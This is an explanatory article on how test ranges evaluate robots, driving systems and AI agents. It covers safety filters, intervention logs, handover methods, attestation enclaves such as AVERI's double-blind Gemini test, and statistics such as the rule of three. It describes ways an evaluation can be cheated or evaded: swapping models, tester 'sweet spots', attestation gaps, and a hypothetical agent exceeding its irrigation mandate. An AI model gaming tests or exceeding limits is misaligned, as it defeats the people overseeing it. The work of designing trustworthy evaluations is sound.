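A safety filter uses a model to predict what a machine will do, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that model. When the Robotarium team compared real robots with its original simulator, the robots moved at 86% and 81% of the predicted speed along the arena's two axes and turned at 46% of the predicted rate. After the team corrected the simulator, its paths differed from the real ones by an average of 5 millimetres in a test.

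Errors that change from moment to moment are harder to correct. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019), in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, extended the method to handle disturbances such as slipping wheels and lost radio messages, so that the Robotarium could run without supervision. In the wall example, if slipping could add as much as 0.05 metres per second towards the wall, the filter could subtract that from every speed limit. At 0.7 metres away, the robot would then approach at no more than 0.15 metres per second, and it would stop 5 centimetres short of the original margin.

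Extra caution can't compensate for a badly wrong measurement. If the sensor reported every distance as 0.6 metres too long, the robot would hit the wall at up to 0.1 metres per second while the filter calculated that it was still 10 centimetres outside the margin. A red team could cause this error on purpose, so the filter should use sensors the red team can't reach, such as the Robotarium's overhead camera. TACE's Watchdog relies on information from the aircraft itself, so a false satellite signal might shift the geofence along with the aircraft's apparent position.

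A filter can also run out of safe commands. The Robotarium's model assumes that robots can stop instantly, so stopping them all is always allowed. Heavier robots need time to brake, and *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) describes a case where two of them approach a third from opposite sides. Each pair's condition assumes that the middle robot can use its full braking power for that pair, but it can't brake in both directions at once. Assuming weaker brakes than the robots have helps small teams, but the problem returns in large enough ones.

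### Recording interventions as results

A filter that alters a controller's commands also changes the behaviour the range is meant to measure. In one experiment on the Robotarium, a program told 35 robots to drive through the same point, and the filter alone made them spiral around one another. Two of the earliest outside experiments, from Texas and Illinois, used algorithms that treat robots as points with no width. According to the Robotarium team, both succeeded only because the filter prevented collisions. A video of either experiment would make the user's algorithm look more complete than it was.

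Screening programs before they run creates a similar gap. In the five-robot test from 2026, the researchers wanted to compare their controller with an older design, but the older one failed the Robotarium's safety check in simulation, so they could run only their own on real robots. The check protected the hardware, but it also meant that nobody learned how the older design would have behaved on it.

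The log of each intervention should include the controller's original command, the command the machine carried out, the limit that triggered the change and how long the change lasted. If the filter altered 40% of a controller's commands, the operator should not describe the run as a success for the controller. Everything after the first intervention is also less informative, because the machine is no longer where the controller alone would have taken it. A simulation that starts from that moment, like the one the Tongji team uses to study takeovers by safety drivers, can estimate what would have happened without the intervention.

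Repeating a test can hide interventions too. After the Watchdog takes over, the test director may run the scenario again under slightly different conditions. If the report included only the completed run, a system that left its airspace twice would appear to have needed no intervention.

The range's limits should also be looser than the limits under test. If the range shut the valves at the farmer's limit of 20 cubic metres, the agent could never exceed its mandate, and the meter would show the same total for a careful agent as for a reckless one. With a drain that can take 30 cubic metres and an automatic cut-off at 25, the agent could exceed its mandate without flooding the building, and the meter would record by how much.

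## How a range runs another team's system and proves that it did

Safety limits protect a range's machines from a visiting system, but they don't resolve disputes about the result. Suppose the university group in Lisbon sends its robot-arm controller to the range in Bristol, and the operator reports that the arm dropped half the boxes. The group may suspect that the operator loaded an old version or put the boxes in awkward places. If the arm dropped none, a rival group may suspect that a person was steering it. The way the group handed over its system affects whether anyone can check these suspicions.

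### Four ways to hand over a system

RoboChallenge compares four ways to run a team's model on its online fleet of ten robots. The team can send the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the operator loads them onto a local computer. It can send a packaged program that contains both the weights and the software that runs them. It can keep the model on its own server, and the range's computer sends camera images there and receives movements back. Or it can control the robot remotely from its own computer, which requests images from the range and sends commands.

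| Method | Who sees the secrets | Who bears the delay | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the weights | Operator sees the model; team need not see the test | Nobody, but the operator has to get the model working | Operator, by running a different or altered model |
| Send a packaged program | Operator holds the model and its software; team need not see the test | Nobody, if the operator's computer is fast enough | Operator, by running another version; team, by hiding hostile code in the package |
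| Range calls the team's server | Team keeps its model and sees the test images | The robot, which usually waits for each answer | Team, by swapping models or having a person answer |
| Team drives the robot remotely | Team keeps its model and all its software, and sees the test images | The team, which has to plan around it | Team, in the same ways |

With any of these methods, the operator could also miscount successes or leave out a bad run. To guard against this, RoboChallenge lets all participants see videos and machine logs by default, and a user who finds a grading error can ask for a recalculation.

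RoboChallenge has teams drive its robots remotely. Yakefu and colleagues found it very hard to get someone else's model to run correctly on a new computer, because the hardware and software versions rarely match and the team can't debug a machine it has no access to. In their experience of earlier competitions, packaging the program didn't solve the problem. They also decided against having the range call a model on the user's server, because that method assumes the robot stops while the model computes and because many users have no public internet address for the range to call.

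A company may want to protect weights that were expensive to train, while the operator may want to hide a test scene so that nobody can practise on it. Sending the weights to the operator keeps the scene hidden but exposes the weights. Server calls and remote driving protect the weights, but they give the company an image of every scene, which it can keep.

The makers of many AI agents have to connect them to the range over the internet. If the farmer's irrigation agent runs on a commercial language model, for example, the company that built the agent can't send the range the model's weights because it doesn't have them.

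### Isolating submitted software

A range operator that accepts packaged programs runs outside code on its own computers. Model weights aren't automatically safer, because some common file formats for weights can run code when loaded. That code might read another team's model, alter the logs or use the range's computers to attack someone else.

The basic precautions are disconnected computers and clean restarts, both of which SMU planned for its range. The visiting program should also have only one route to the robot, through the safety filter, and no route to the computer that stores the logs. Software containers, which package programs, are a weak barrier on their own because all the containers on a machine share one operating-system core, and a flaw in that core can let a program out. Giving each visiting team a separate computer costs more but removes most of this risk.

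If the team runs the model on its own computers, the range doesn't have to run any of the team's code. The operator handles only messages, such as a request for an image or a command to move a joint, and can reject anything else. A short list of permitted messages is much easier to check than a program with millions of lines. However, the range's server then has to accept connections from the internet, and the Robotarium's server has already been attacked.

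### Driving a robot through a slow connection

A team that drives a robot remotely has to deal with network delay. RoboChallenge chose robots that accept up to 100 position commands a second, or one every 10 milliseconds. If a round trip to the range takes 150 milliseconds, which is plausible between continents, the robot could carry out 15 commands in that time. A robot that waited for a reply after every command would make fewer than seven movements a second, even if the model answered instantly.

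To avoid this, RoboChallenge records the exact time it captured each set of camera images and joint positions, and keeps a queue of commands that the robot carries out in order. The team can add commands at any time and check how many are left.

For example, suppose a model needs 100 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, or 100 commands. With the 150-millisecond connection, a new plan arrives 250 milliseconds after the range took the picture. One cycle might work like this:

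1. **Picture.** The team requests an image while 30 commands remain in the queue, which is enough to keep the robot moving for 300 milliseconds.
2. **Plan.** The image travels to the team, the model plans the next 100 commands, and the reply travels back. By then the robot has carried out 25 of the 30 queued commands.
3. **Trim.** The new plan starts from the moment of the picture, so its first 30 commands cover time that the old queue already fills. The team's software drops them and sends the other 70.
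4. **Repeat.** The queue now holds 75 commands. When it falls to 30 again, the team requests another image.

The robot never pauses, but it reacts slowly. If a cup slips just after one picture, the next comes 700 milliseconds later, and the robot doesn't act on it until a second after the slip. Shorter plans and more frequent pictures would reduce the delay, but not below the 250 milliseconds that each plan takes to arrive.

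The software needs the timestamp because internet delays vary. Without it, the software could not determine whether the picture was 80 or 200 milliseconds old, and might drop too few or too many commands.

Users can't withdraw a command once it is in the queue, so an emergency stop should empty the queue as well as halt the arm. RoboChallenge's sample program waits for the queue to empty before requesting the next image, which gives steady pictures but adds a pause. Pauses do little harm in RoboChallenge's first 30 tasks, such as stacking bowls or opening a drawer, because the objects mostly stay put. In a test with moving objects, a team in a distant country could score worse than a local one with an identical model because its pauses would be longer.

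### The person who resets the table

After each attempt, someone has to put the cup or box back, and that person can affect the score as much as the model does. Yakefu and colleagues report that the measured success rate can change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and model.

One study compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Experienced testers had recorded the demonstrations that the models trained on, and tried to place objects as they had in those recordings. New testers saw only the written task. The third kind were the models' own developers, who wanted a high score. The developers got better results than the others, and the new testers' results varied the most.

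One developer learned from earlier attempts that the model succeeded more often with the box in certain positions and orientations, and a plot of the box placements shows that the developer kept using these "sweet spots". The positions would have looked random to an observer. New testers could place the box in a sweet spot by accident, or in a spot where the model always failed.

RoboChallenge doesn't let the tester choose where the objects start. The team keeps some of the recorded demonstrations out of the training data and overlays the first image of one of them on the live camera picture. The tester then moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues report that this gives steadier results than having experienced testers place the objects themselves, and that the tester doesn't need to know the task well. They leave the lighting uncontrolled because they think a good model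 should cope with small changes.

Fixed positions create a different risk, because a model could become good at those particular scenes. Yakefu and colleagues hadn't seen this happen. They also propose a stricter way to compare models, in which the tester sets up the scene before a computer picks a model at random. The tester never learns which model is running, so they can't favour it. RoboChallenge did not offer this method in October 2025.

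Grading leaves room for judgement too, especially when a robot completes only part of a task. RoboChallenge gives each attempt up to ten points for the stages completed and deducts half a point for each retry. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has three people score every attempt independently under a double-blind protocol and averages their scores. It also publishes the videos and accepts appeals.

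RoboDojo's real-world part has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each task. Its operators use an image overlay to reproduce fixed layouts, as RoboChallenge's do, and also fix the lights, cameras and arms in place. When Chen and colleagues ran the whole test three times with each of three models, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, though individual tasks varied more. The 180 attempts took about 3.4 hours with the model on a local network.

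In the ranking of 3 July 2026, the best model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, or about 23 of the 180. Human experts controlling the same robots succeeded every time. π0.5 had also topped RoboChallenge's first ranking, which used different tasks.

### Which model was it?

Careful resetting and blind scoring don't reveal which model is sending the commands. Yakefu and colleagues admit that RoboChallenge cannot check this. A user could run a different model from the one they named, or have a person control the robot. "We try to believe in the integrity of the users", they write, and they encourage everyone to publish their models and code.

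Users can gain a lot by cheating. RoboChallenge lets them enter either a separate model for each task or one general model for all the tasks. Copies of π0.5 that the platform's staff trained separately for each task succeeded 42.67% of the time, while general versions that college volunteers trained on about 50 demonstrations of each task succeeded 17.67% of the time. Some of the gap comes from the general versions' smaller amount of training data, but a user who passed off 30 specialists as one general model could still expect a much higher ranking.

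A team can test privately on RoboDojo by running its model on its own server, but to earn a verified place in the ranking it must release the model, code and settings so that others can repeat the test. RoboDojo also tests each entry on hidden layouts to check that the team hasn't tuned its model to the public ones. The hidden layouts lose some of their value with use, because a team that runs its own server receives pictures of them. To avoid commercial influence, RoboDojo accepts no money or help from companies in running the evaluation.

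Disclosure works well for universities. A company whose weights are its main asset will probably settle for an unverified result.

Another solution is to build a copy of the range instead of delegating the tests. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bench that costs about $1,050 and consists of a small robot arm, two cameras, a photographer's light box and a set of household objects. A person who had never seen the bench assembled it within an hour. Software helps the builder line up the cameras with pictures from the original, and an image overlay shows where to place the objects in each of 90 test scenes.

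The arm needs more care because people assemble it from printed parts, and the motors' starting angles differ between copies. The builder moves each joint to a standard position and then to its limits while the software records the motor readings. The model outputs joint angles in degrees, and the software uses the readings to convert them into motor values for that arm.

Huang and colleagues ran four models on the original bench and on a copy in another place to test whether the two gave the same results. On five tasks that the models had trained for, the average success rate was 49% on the original and 48% on the copy. On three tasks with changed objects, it was 55% and 50%. The differences are small, but the team compared only tasks on which the models had already done well, and each model attempted each task just five times.

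With a bench like this, a team avoids the delay, the queue for a slot and the risk of exposing its weights. But the team places the objects and grades the results itself, which puts it in the same position as the developers who found the sweet spots. Outsiders can check a surprising result only if the team releases the model. The approach also depends on cheap hardware, so nobody will use it to copy a water plant.

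### Attestation, step by step

With attestation, a company can prove which software ran without publishing it. The best public example of its use in testing is a test of an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rather than a robot. AVERI reported the test in August 2026. Google never saw AVERI's test prompts, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. AVERI is an American non-profit that, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, is trying to make outside audits of leading AI companies effective and universal.

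In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that evaluators previously either gave the company their prompts, which it could then train on, or received the weights, which they could leak. A range that tests robots through server calls faces the same problem with its scenes. "Double-blind" here means that each side's secrets stay hidden from the other, whereas in RoboDojo it refers to how people score the attempts.

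OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial involving the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used an openly available model as a stand-in. The 2026 test used real secrets on both sides. Its prompts came from an unused reserve that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, keeps for its AILuminate safety test.

The test ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. The steps below come from MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, which summarises the joint technical report, and from general descriptions of how attestation works.

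1. **Approval.** Google and AVERI each submitted code and approved the other's. They also agreed in advance who would receive the results.
2. **Measurement.** As an enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware and software it loads. The fingerprint is a number that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that nobody can extract, according to *Attestable Audits* (2025). NVIDIA, whose H100 processor ran the model, builds the key for its newer Blackwell chips into the silicon at manufacture.
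4. **Check.** A verification service confirms the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values for the genuine software. If they differ, nobody sends anything.
5. **Delivery.** Google's weights and AVERI's prompts entered the enclave in encrypted form. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a similar system, the user's computer and the enclave first agree on a shared secret key, and the user's computer sends data only after the check succeeds.
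6. **Result.** The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it graded before giving Google a confidential report.

The approval step was difficult because Google and AVERI each had code that they wanted to keep private. In a simpler case, two people who want to know which of them is richer, without revealing their wealth, can write a short program together, read every line and let an enclave run it. In the technical report's solution, each side could hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts could use only functions on an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, because that code had no way to send the prompts out.

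The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's own functions remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI still trusted Google to some extent. Outsiders can't reproduce some of the system software exactly, because Google builds it with private signing keys.

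Some of this dependence looks avoidable. The same Google service, Confidential Space, now works with an independent verification service from Intel, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* on a 2025 security review of Confidential Space. Using Intel's service would shift some of the trust from Google to Intel, which also makes the processor.

AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of AI models from Google DeepMind and other developers. The public can learn how the test worked, but AVERI published no score for Gemini. The model tested was the fastest and cheapest in its family when Google released it in 2025, and it fitted on one graphics processor. A leading model in 2026 would need many processors, and the team lists encrypted clusters as its next goal.

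The report cites NVIDIA's measurements that the encryption slows the computer by less than 5%. If a robot's model takes 100 milliseconds to plan, this adds at most 5 milliseconds, which is half the time between commands at 100 commands a second. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which a range could reduce by using the same agreement and small program for every visiting team.

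### Attestation for a robot

The range in Bristol could run the arm's controller in an enclave for the Lisbon group. The group would check the enclave's fingerprint, send its encrypted weights and receive signed logs of every image and command. The operator could not read the weights or load an older version without the group noticing. The check should include a fresh random number from the group so that the operator can't reuse an old signed report.

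Because the group keeps its code secret from the operator, the operator can't use a check like the hardware gate at Duke, which reads each script before it runs. A range that accepts encrypted controllers therefore depends entirely on isolation and on filtering the commands the controllers send.

Attestation could also help with the problem RoboChallenge acknowledges. If users ran their models in enclaves on their own premises, each batch of commands could carry a signature tied to the model's fingerprint. The range could then confirm that the same general model had performed all 30 tasks. This would not work for an agent built on a commercial language model unless the company behind that model offered attestation.

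The fingerprint covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features and found that the system loaded configuration files after the chip took the fingerprint. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious employee could have used such a file to load hostile code without changing the fingerprint. A range could have the same gap if the enclave read the arm's speed limits or the camera's settings from an unmeasured file.

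The chips have flaws too. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that Google found five vulnerabilities in the code behind Intel TDX, the memory protection that the AVERI test used. CENSUS, a security company, tested the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA hardware on Google's cloud. Its *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* concludes that the basic guarantees hold but some weaknesses need attention. A range operator has physical access to the computer, and so has more opportunity to tamper with it than a remote attacker. *Attestable Audits* points out that a signed fingerprint at least lets users refuse a version of the software with a known flaw.

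### What the chip can't see

AVERI's test consisted entirely of text, so the enclave could contain all of it, but most of a robot test happens outside the computer. The camera is usually an ordinary device on a cable, and an operator could unplug it and feed in a recording. A camera with its own signing key would guard against this, and a random number on a screen in the camera's view would help show that the pictures are new.

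Neither measure stops someone from moving the box. Suppose the operator in Bristol wants the Lisbon controller to do well, because a good result will bring in customers. Between attempts, the operator moves the box a few centimetres towards a position where the controller tends to succeed. Every signature is still valid, because the camera is genuine, the pictures are new and the approved controller is running, but the success rate is misleading. An operator who preferred a rival could move the box to a harder position. Testers can also do this without any bad intent, as RoboChallenge found with its new testers.

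The best protection is to limit the operator's choices. The group could draw the layouts at random just before each attempt, and the range could save the overlay image so that anyone can check how closely the box matched the layout. A second camera at another angle would make the scene harder to fake. People who don't know whose controller is running should reset the table and score the videos. The operator should also number every attempt in a signed log, because otherwise it could run the test five times and report only the best result.

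For the farmer's agent, a range could attest to the software and sign every message from the moisture probe, but an operator could still put the probe in a cup of water. The agent would get readings of wet soil and leave the pumps off, and the logs would make it look careful and well within its limit. A second probe in the same bed, or a scale under the bed, would record that the soil was dry.

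## How many runs a verdict needs, and whether it holds outside the range

Suppose the operator in Bristol ran the right controller, nobody moved the box, every log is genuine, and the arm handled ten boxes without dropping any. The group in Lisbon still can't tell how often the arm would drop a box in a warehouse. Ten runs rarely expose an uncommon fault, and signatures on the logs can't show how a warehouse differs from the range.

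### The rule of three

If a system fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of ten clean runs in a row, so after ten clean runs the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

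| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |

RoboDojo gives each robot model ten attempts at a task, so a model with a perfect score might still fail one time in four. If the farmer's irrigation agent ran for 300 nights without a flood, its true flood rate could be as high as 1% a night, or three or four floods a year. One flood during those 300 nights would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

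Driving needs far more runs. Liu and colleagues put the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan at three per million miles. A self-driving car would have to cover a million miles without a crash before a tester could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that its crash rate was no higher. At 30 mph that takes 33,000 hours, or nearly four years of nonstop driving.

Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver would average three crashes over the million miles and have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. To have a 50% chance of passing, it would need to crash less than a quarter as often as people do.

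Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing for them takes even greater distances. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) say in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that showing a death rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change can require new evidence.

The rule also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of real use. A hundred nights on the same dry bed are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a bed with a leaking pipe. The rule offers almost no protection against an attacker, because a forged reading that random testing would find only once in 10,000 tries will fool the agent every time once the attacker knows it.

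### Importance sampling

Testers can reach a verdict in fewer runs by staging dangerous events far more often than they happen on the road, then correcting for the difference. This technique is called importance sampling. Each run x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

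For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one lap in 10,000, and the system under test crashes in 20% of these cases and at no other time. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 crashes per 100,000 laps. The tester doesn't know this rate and can run at most 1,000 laps.

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous cut-in per lap | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
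| Cut-ins expected in 1,000 laps | 0.1 | 500 |
| Crashes expected in 1,000 laps | 0.02 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Likely estimate of crashes per lap | 0 | 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002 |

A tester using ordinary traffic has a 98% chance of seeing no crash and learning almost nothing. Altered traffic produces 100 crashes, which the tester can scale down to get the correct crash rate.

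The simulator at Mcity applies the method to whole streets of virtual cars. Liu and colleagues explain in Part I of their study that the software scores every car near the one under test at each moment. For each move a nearby driver might make, it multiplies how often real drivers make that move by how likely the move is to end in a crash. The car with the highest score becomes more likely to make its dangerous moves, while the others drive normally.

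For each altered move, the software records the ratio of p to q, then multiplies these ratios to get the lap's weight. If a virtual driver makes one move that the test has made 100 times more common and another that it has made 50 times more common, the lap gets a weight of 1/5,000.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate when the system fails in situations the tester thought were safe. Suppose the car in the example also crashed on one ordinary lap, perhaps because of a shadow on the road. Ordinary laps are almost all of real driving but only half of the test, so this crash has a weight of 2. It would count for 100 times as much as all the cut-in crashes combined, so the estimate would depend on whether such a crash happened to occur during the test.

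This is a practical worry at Mcity because the software predicts danger from how a typical human driver would cope. A fault peculiar to the software under test may appear where a human would be in no danger. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. To limit the problem, their method mixes some natural driving into the altered car's behaviour, but this can't guarantee that a rare fault will turn up.

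### Mcity's verdict on Autoware

Liu and colleagues published their assessment of Autoware in October 2026. One part resembles a driving test of 14 skills, such as following another car or stopping for a pedestrian. The other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole laps of the simulated town.

For the skills test, the team varied the difficulty of each situation. For cut-ins, for instance, it calculated how hard Autoware would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with 11,701 cut-ins recorded in real traffic. It left out cases that needed almost no response and cases that no human driver could have survived. Autoware attempted each of the remaining 783 cases, spread across 14 skills, three times, and one collision was enough to fail a skill.

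Autoware passed six of the 14. These are some of the results, all from Liu and colleagues.

| Situation | Collisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 6.7% | Fail |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 56% | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% | Fail |
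| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |

The collision rates are more useful than the verdicts. Autoware failed both the left-turn test and the test with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it collided about 30 times as often in the pedestrian test. A system can also pass a test while driving poorly. Autoware never hit a car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of those cases, and a car that brakes harder than necessary is more likely to be hit from behind.

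The team attaches a 95% confidence level to a pass, but that level depends on the assumption that any car passing one case will very probably pass similar ones. The roundabout fault that froze Autoware is a counterexample, because a car with that fault could pass every case around the one position that triggers it.

In the lap test, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This comparison depends on how realistic the virtual traffic is. When Liu and colleagues ran the simulated town with only virtual human drivers, those drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records.

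The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tuned the virtual drivers to produce it. Each driver sometimes ignores a nearby car for a short time, as a distracted person might. Over several rounds, the team adjusted the probability of different kinds of error until the simulated crashes resembled the recorded ones. A close match therefore shows that the tuning worked, but predicting the crash rate of a town whose records were not used in the tuning would be a stronger check.

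Crash records also miss minor bumps that nobody reports, while the simulator can count every contact. These unreported bumps can't explain so large a gap. Even if only a fifth of Autoware's collisions were serious enough for a police report, it would still crash about 200 times as often as a person.

Autoware also had an advantage because the team gave it the exact positions of the other cars, as in the track tests. The crash rate therefore doesn't reflect any mistakes it might make in recognising them.

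Autoware crashed often enough that the test didn't really need importance sampling, since 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about three crashes. The method will matter much more for a car that is nearly as safe as a person. The result is also old, because Liu and colleagues reported the same crash rate in May 2025, and Autoware's developers have had well over a year since then to improve the software.

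Very little of this happened on the track. The team tested a Tesla on two of the 14 skills, with five cases each at about 20 mph, and it passed all ten. The team also drove a Lincoln running Autoware for several laps on Mcity's augmented-reality platform and saw the same general kinds of crashes as in simulation, but did not give a crash rate. The team says it wanted to show that the method could work on a track, not to produce a full set of results.

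The team chose the cases to cover different levels of risk, so they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of 26%. The passes are good evidence that this Tesla could stop for a dummy child in daylight, but they can't support a claim about its safety in general.

### False confidence and false alarms

More laps make an estimate more precise without making the simulator more accurate. Suppose dangerous cut-ins are three times as common in the real town as in the model. Every weight would then be three times too small, and a million laps would give a precise estimate that was a third of the true value.

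Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. They distinguish false confidence, where a system passes in a simulator that is easier than the real world and then fails on the road, from false alarms, where a simulator that is too harsh or simply wrong leads engineers to spend weeks on failures that would never happen on the road.

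The two errors need separate counts. In this invented example, a team runs the same 100 scenarios in a simulator and on a track.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 80 | 3 |
| **Fails in the simulator** | 7 | 10 |

The simulator and the track agree 90% of the time, but the simulator missed three of the 13 real failures (23%), and seven of the 17 failures it reported were false alarms. An operator who uses the simulator to find bugs can tolerate the false alarms, but one who uses it to approve a vehicle should worry much more about the missed failures.

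Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that would let researchers fill in tables like this. Most published work measures something else, often how closely simulated camera images match real ones, and counts a closer match as progress. But a more realistic image may not change how the car drives, whereas a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car was only just going to stop. Of the 235 studies, 61 reported at least two of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three reported all four, and even those don't necessarily trace a sensor error through to a change in the verdict.

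Paired runs can also correct for a simulator's errors without fixing the simulator. Suppose a controller fails 26% of 50 runs on the real machine and 20% of the same 50 scenarios in simulation. Over 10,000 simulated scenarios it fails 15%, so the 50 were about five points harder than usual. A simple correction subtracts those five points from the real failure rate, giving 21%. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method, Sim2Val, that builds on this idea. The correction helps only if the simulator's errors are consistent enough that scenarios that are hard in simulation tend to be hard in reality too.

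### Ranking robots without the robot

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to replace most of the real runs with a simulated copy of a two-armed humanoid robot, its cameras and the objects on its table. It compares six robot-control models on seven tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a cup on a plate.

Each of the six models made 20 attempts at each task on the real robot and 200 in simulation. The real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most, and the models ranked in the same order in both.

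This agreement is closer than chance should allow. A robot with a true success rate of 50% will score below 40% or above 60% in about a quarter of 20-attempt tests. For the three stronger models, which mostly succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, even a perfect simulator should typically have differed from the real scores by about nine points. The published gaps for those models average about 2.5 points. The real results may have varied less than 20 independent attempts would, for example if the operators spread the starting positions evenly over the table. Another team should repeat the comparison before a range relies on it.

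The matching order is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The top two models, X-VLA and π0.5, scored 65.7% and 63.6% on the real robot, a difference of three successes in 140 attempts. A second set of real attempts could easily have reversed their order. But both the simulator and the real robot clearly separate the three strong models from the three weak ones, which each succeeded less than 10% of the time overall.

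The method has a bigger problem for range operators, who have to judge one finished controller. Wang and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on simulated data, so the simulator and the robot ran different models. Their results compare families of models, which helps a laboratory decide what to develop. But if an operator retrained a finished controller for the simulator, the result would be a different controller.

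To get these savings, the team first had to record 3,525 demonstrations by people controlling the real robot and replay them in simulation, retrying with slightly different object positions until the movements worked. That work makes sense for a laboratory that will compare dozens of models on the same table, but it would be wasteful for a range that tests each visiting system only once.

One part of R2S-Eval would suit a range. An AI model compares videos of two attempts and picks the better one based on smoothness and progress as well as success. It can distinguish a robot that picks up a cup cleanly from one that drops it and tries again, which a count of successes can't. The model's choices matched those of human viewers about 92% of the time. When two videos were nearly equal, it tended to pick the one shown first, so the team randomised the order.

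### Waymo's record on the road

Road records avoid the reality gap, and the most useful ones come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo says they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 55. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count as low as three would be unlikely if Waymo's long-run average over the same distance were above eight, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

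The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million miles. It counted 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. A verdict from one city may therefore not hold in another, even for the same company.

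On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. It says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

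The crash record and the ban don't contradict each other. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, not freeways. A car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone also adds nothing to a crash count, even though it put the workers behind the cones in danger. A range that records only collisions would give the same car a clean result, so ranges should also record entries into forbidden areas, near misses and disobeyed signals.

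Waymo had already tried to fix the fault by recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June. In April, six of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. In its recall notice, Waymo blamed software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. It brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. California's regulator said the November incidents happened despite those corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

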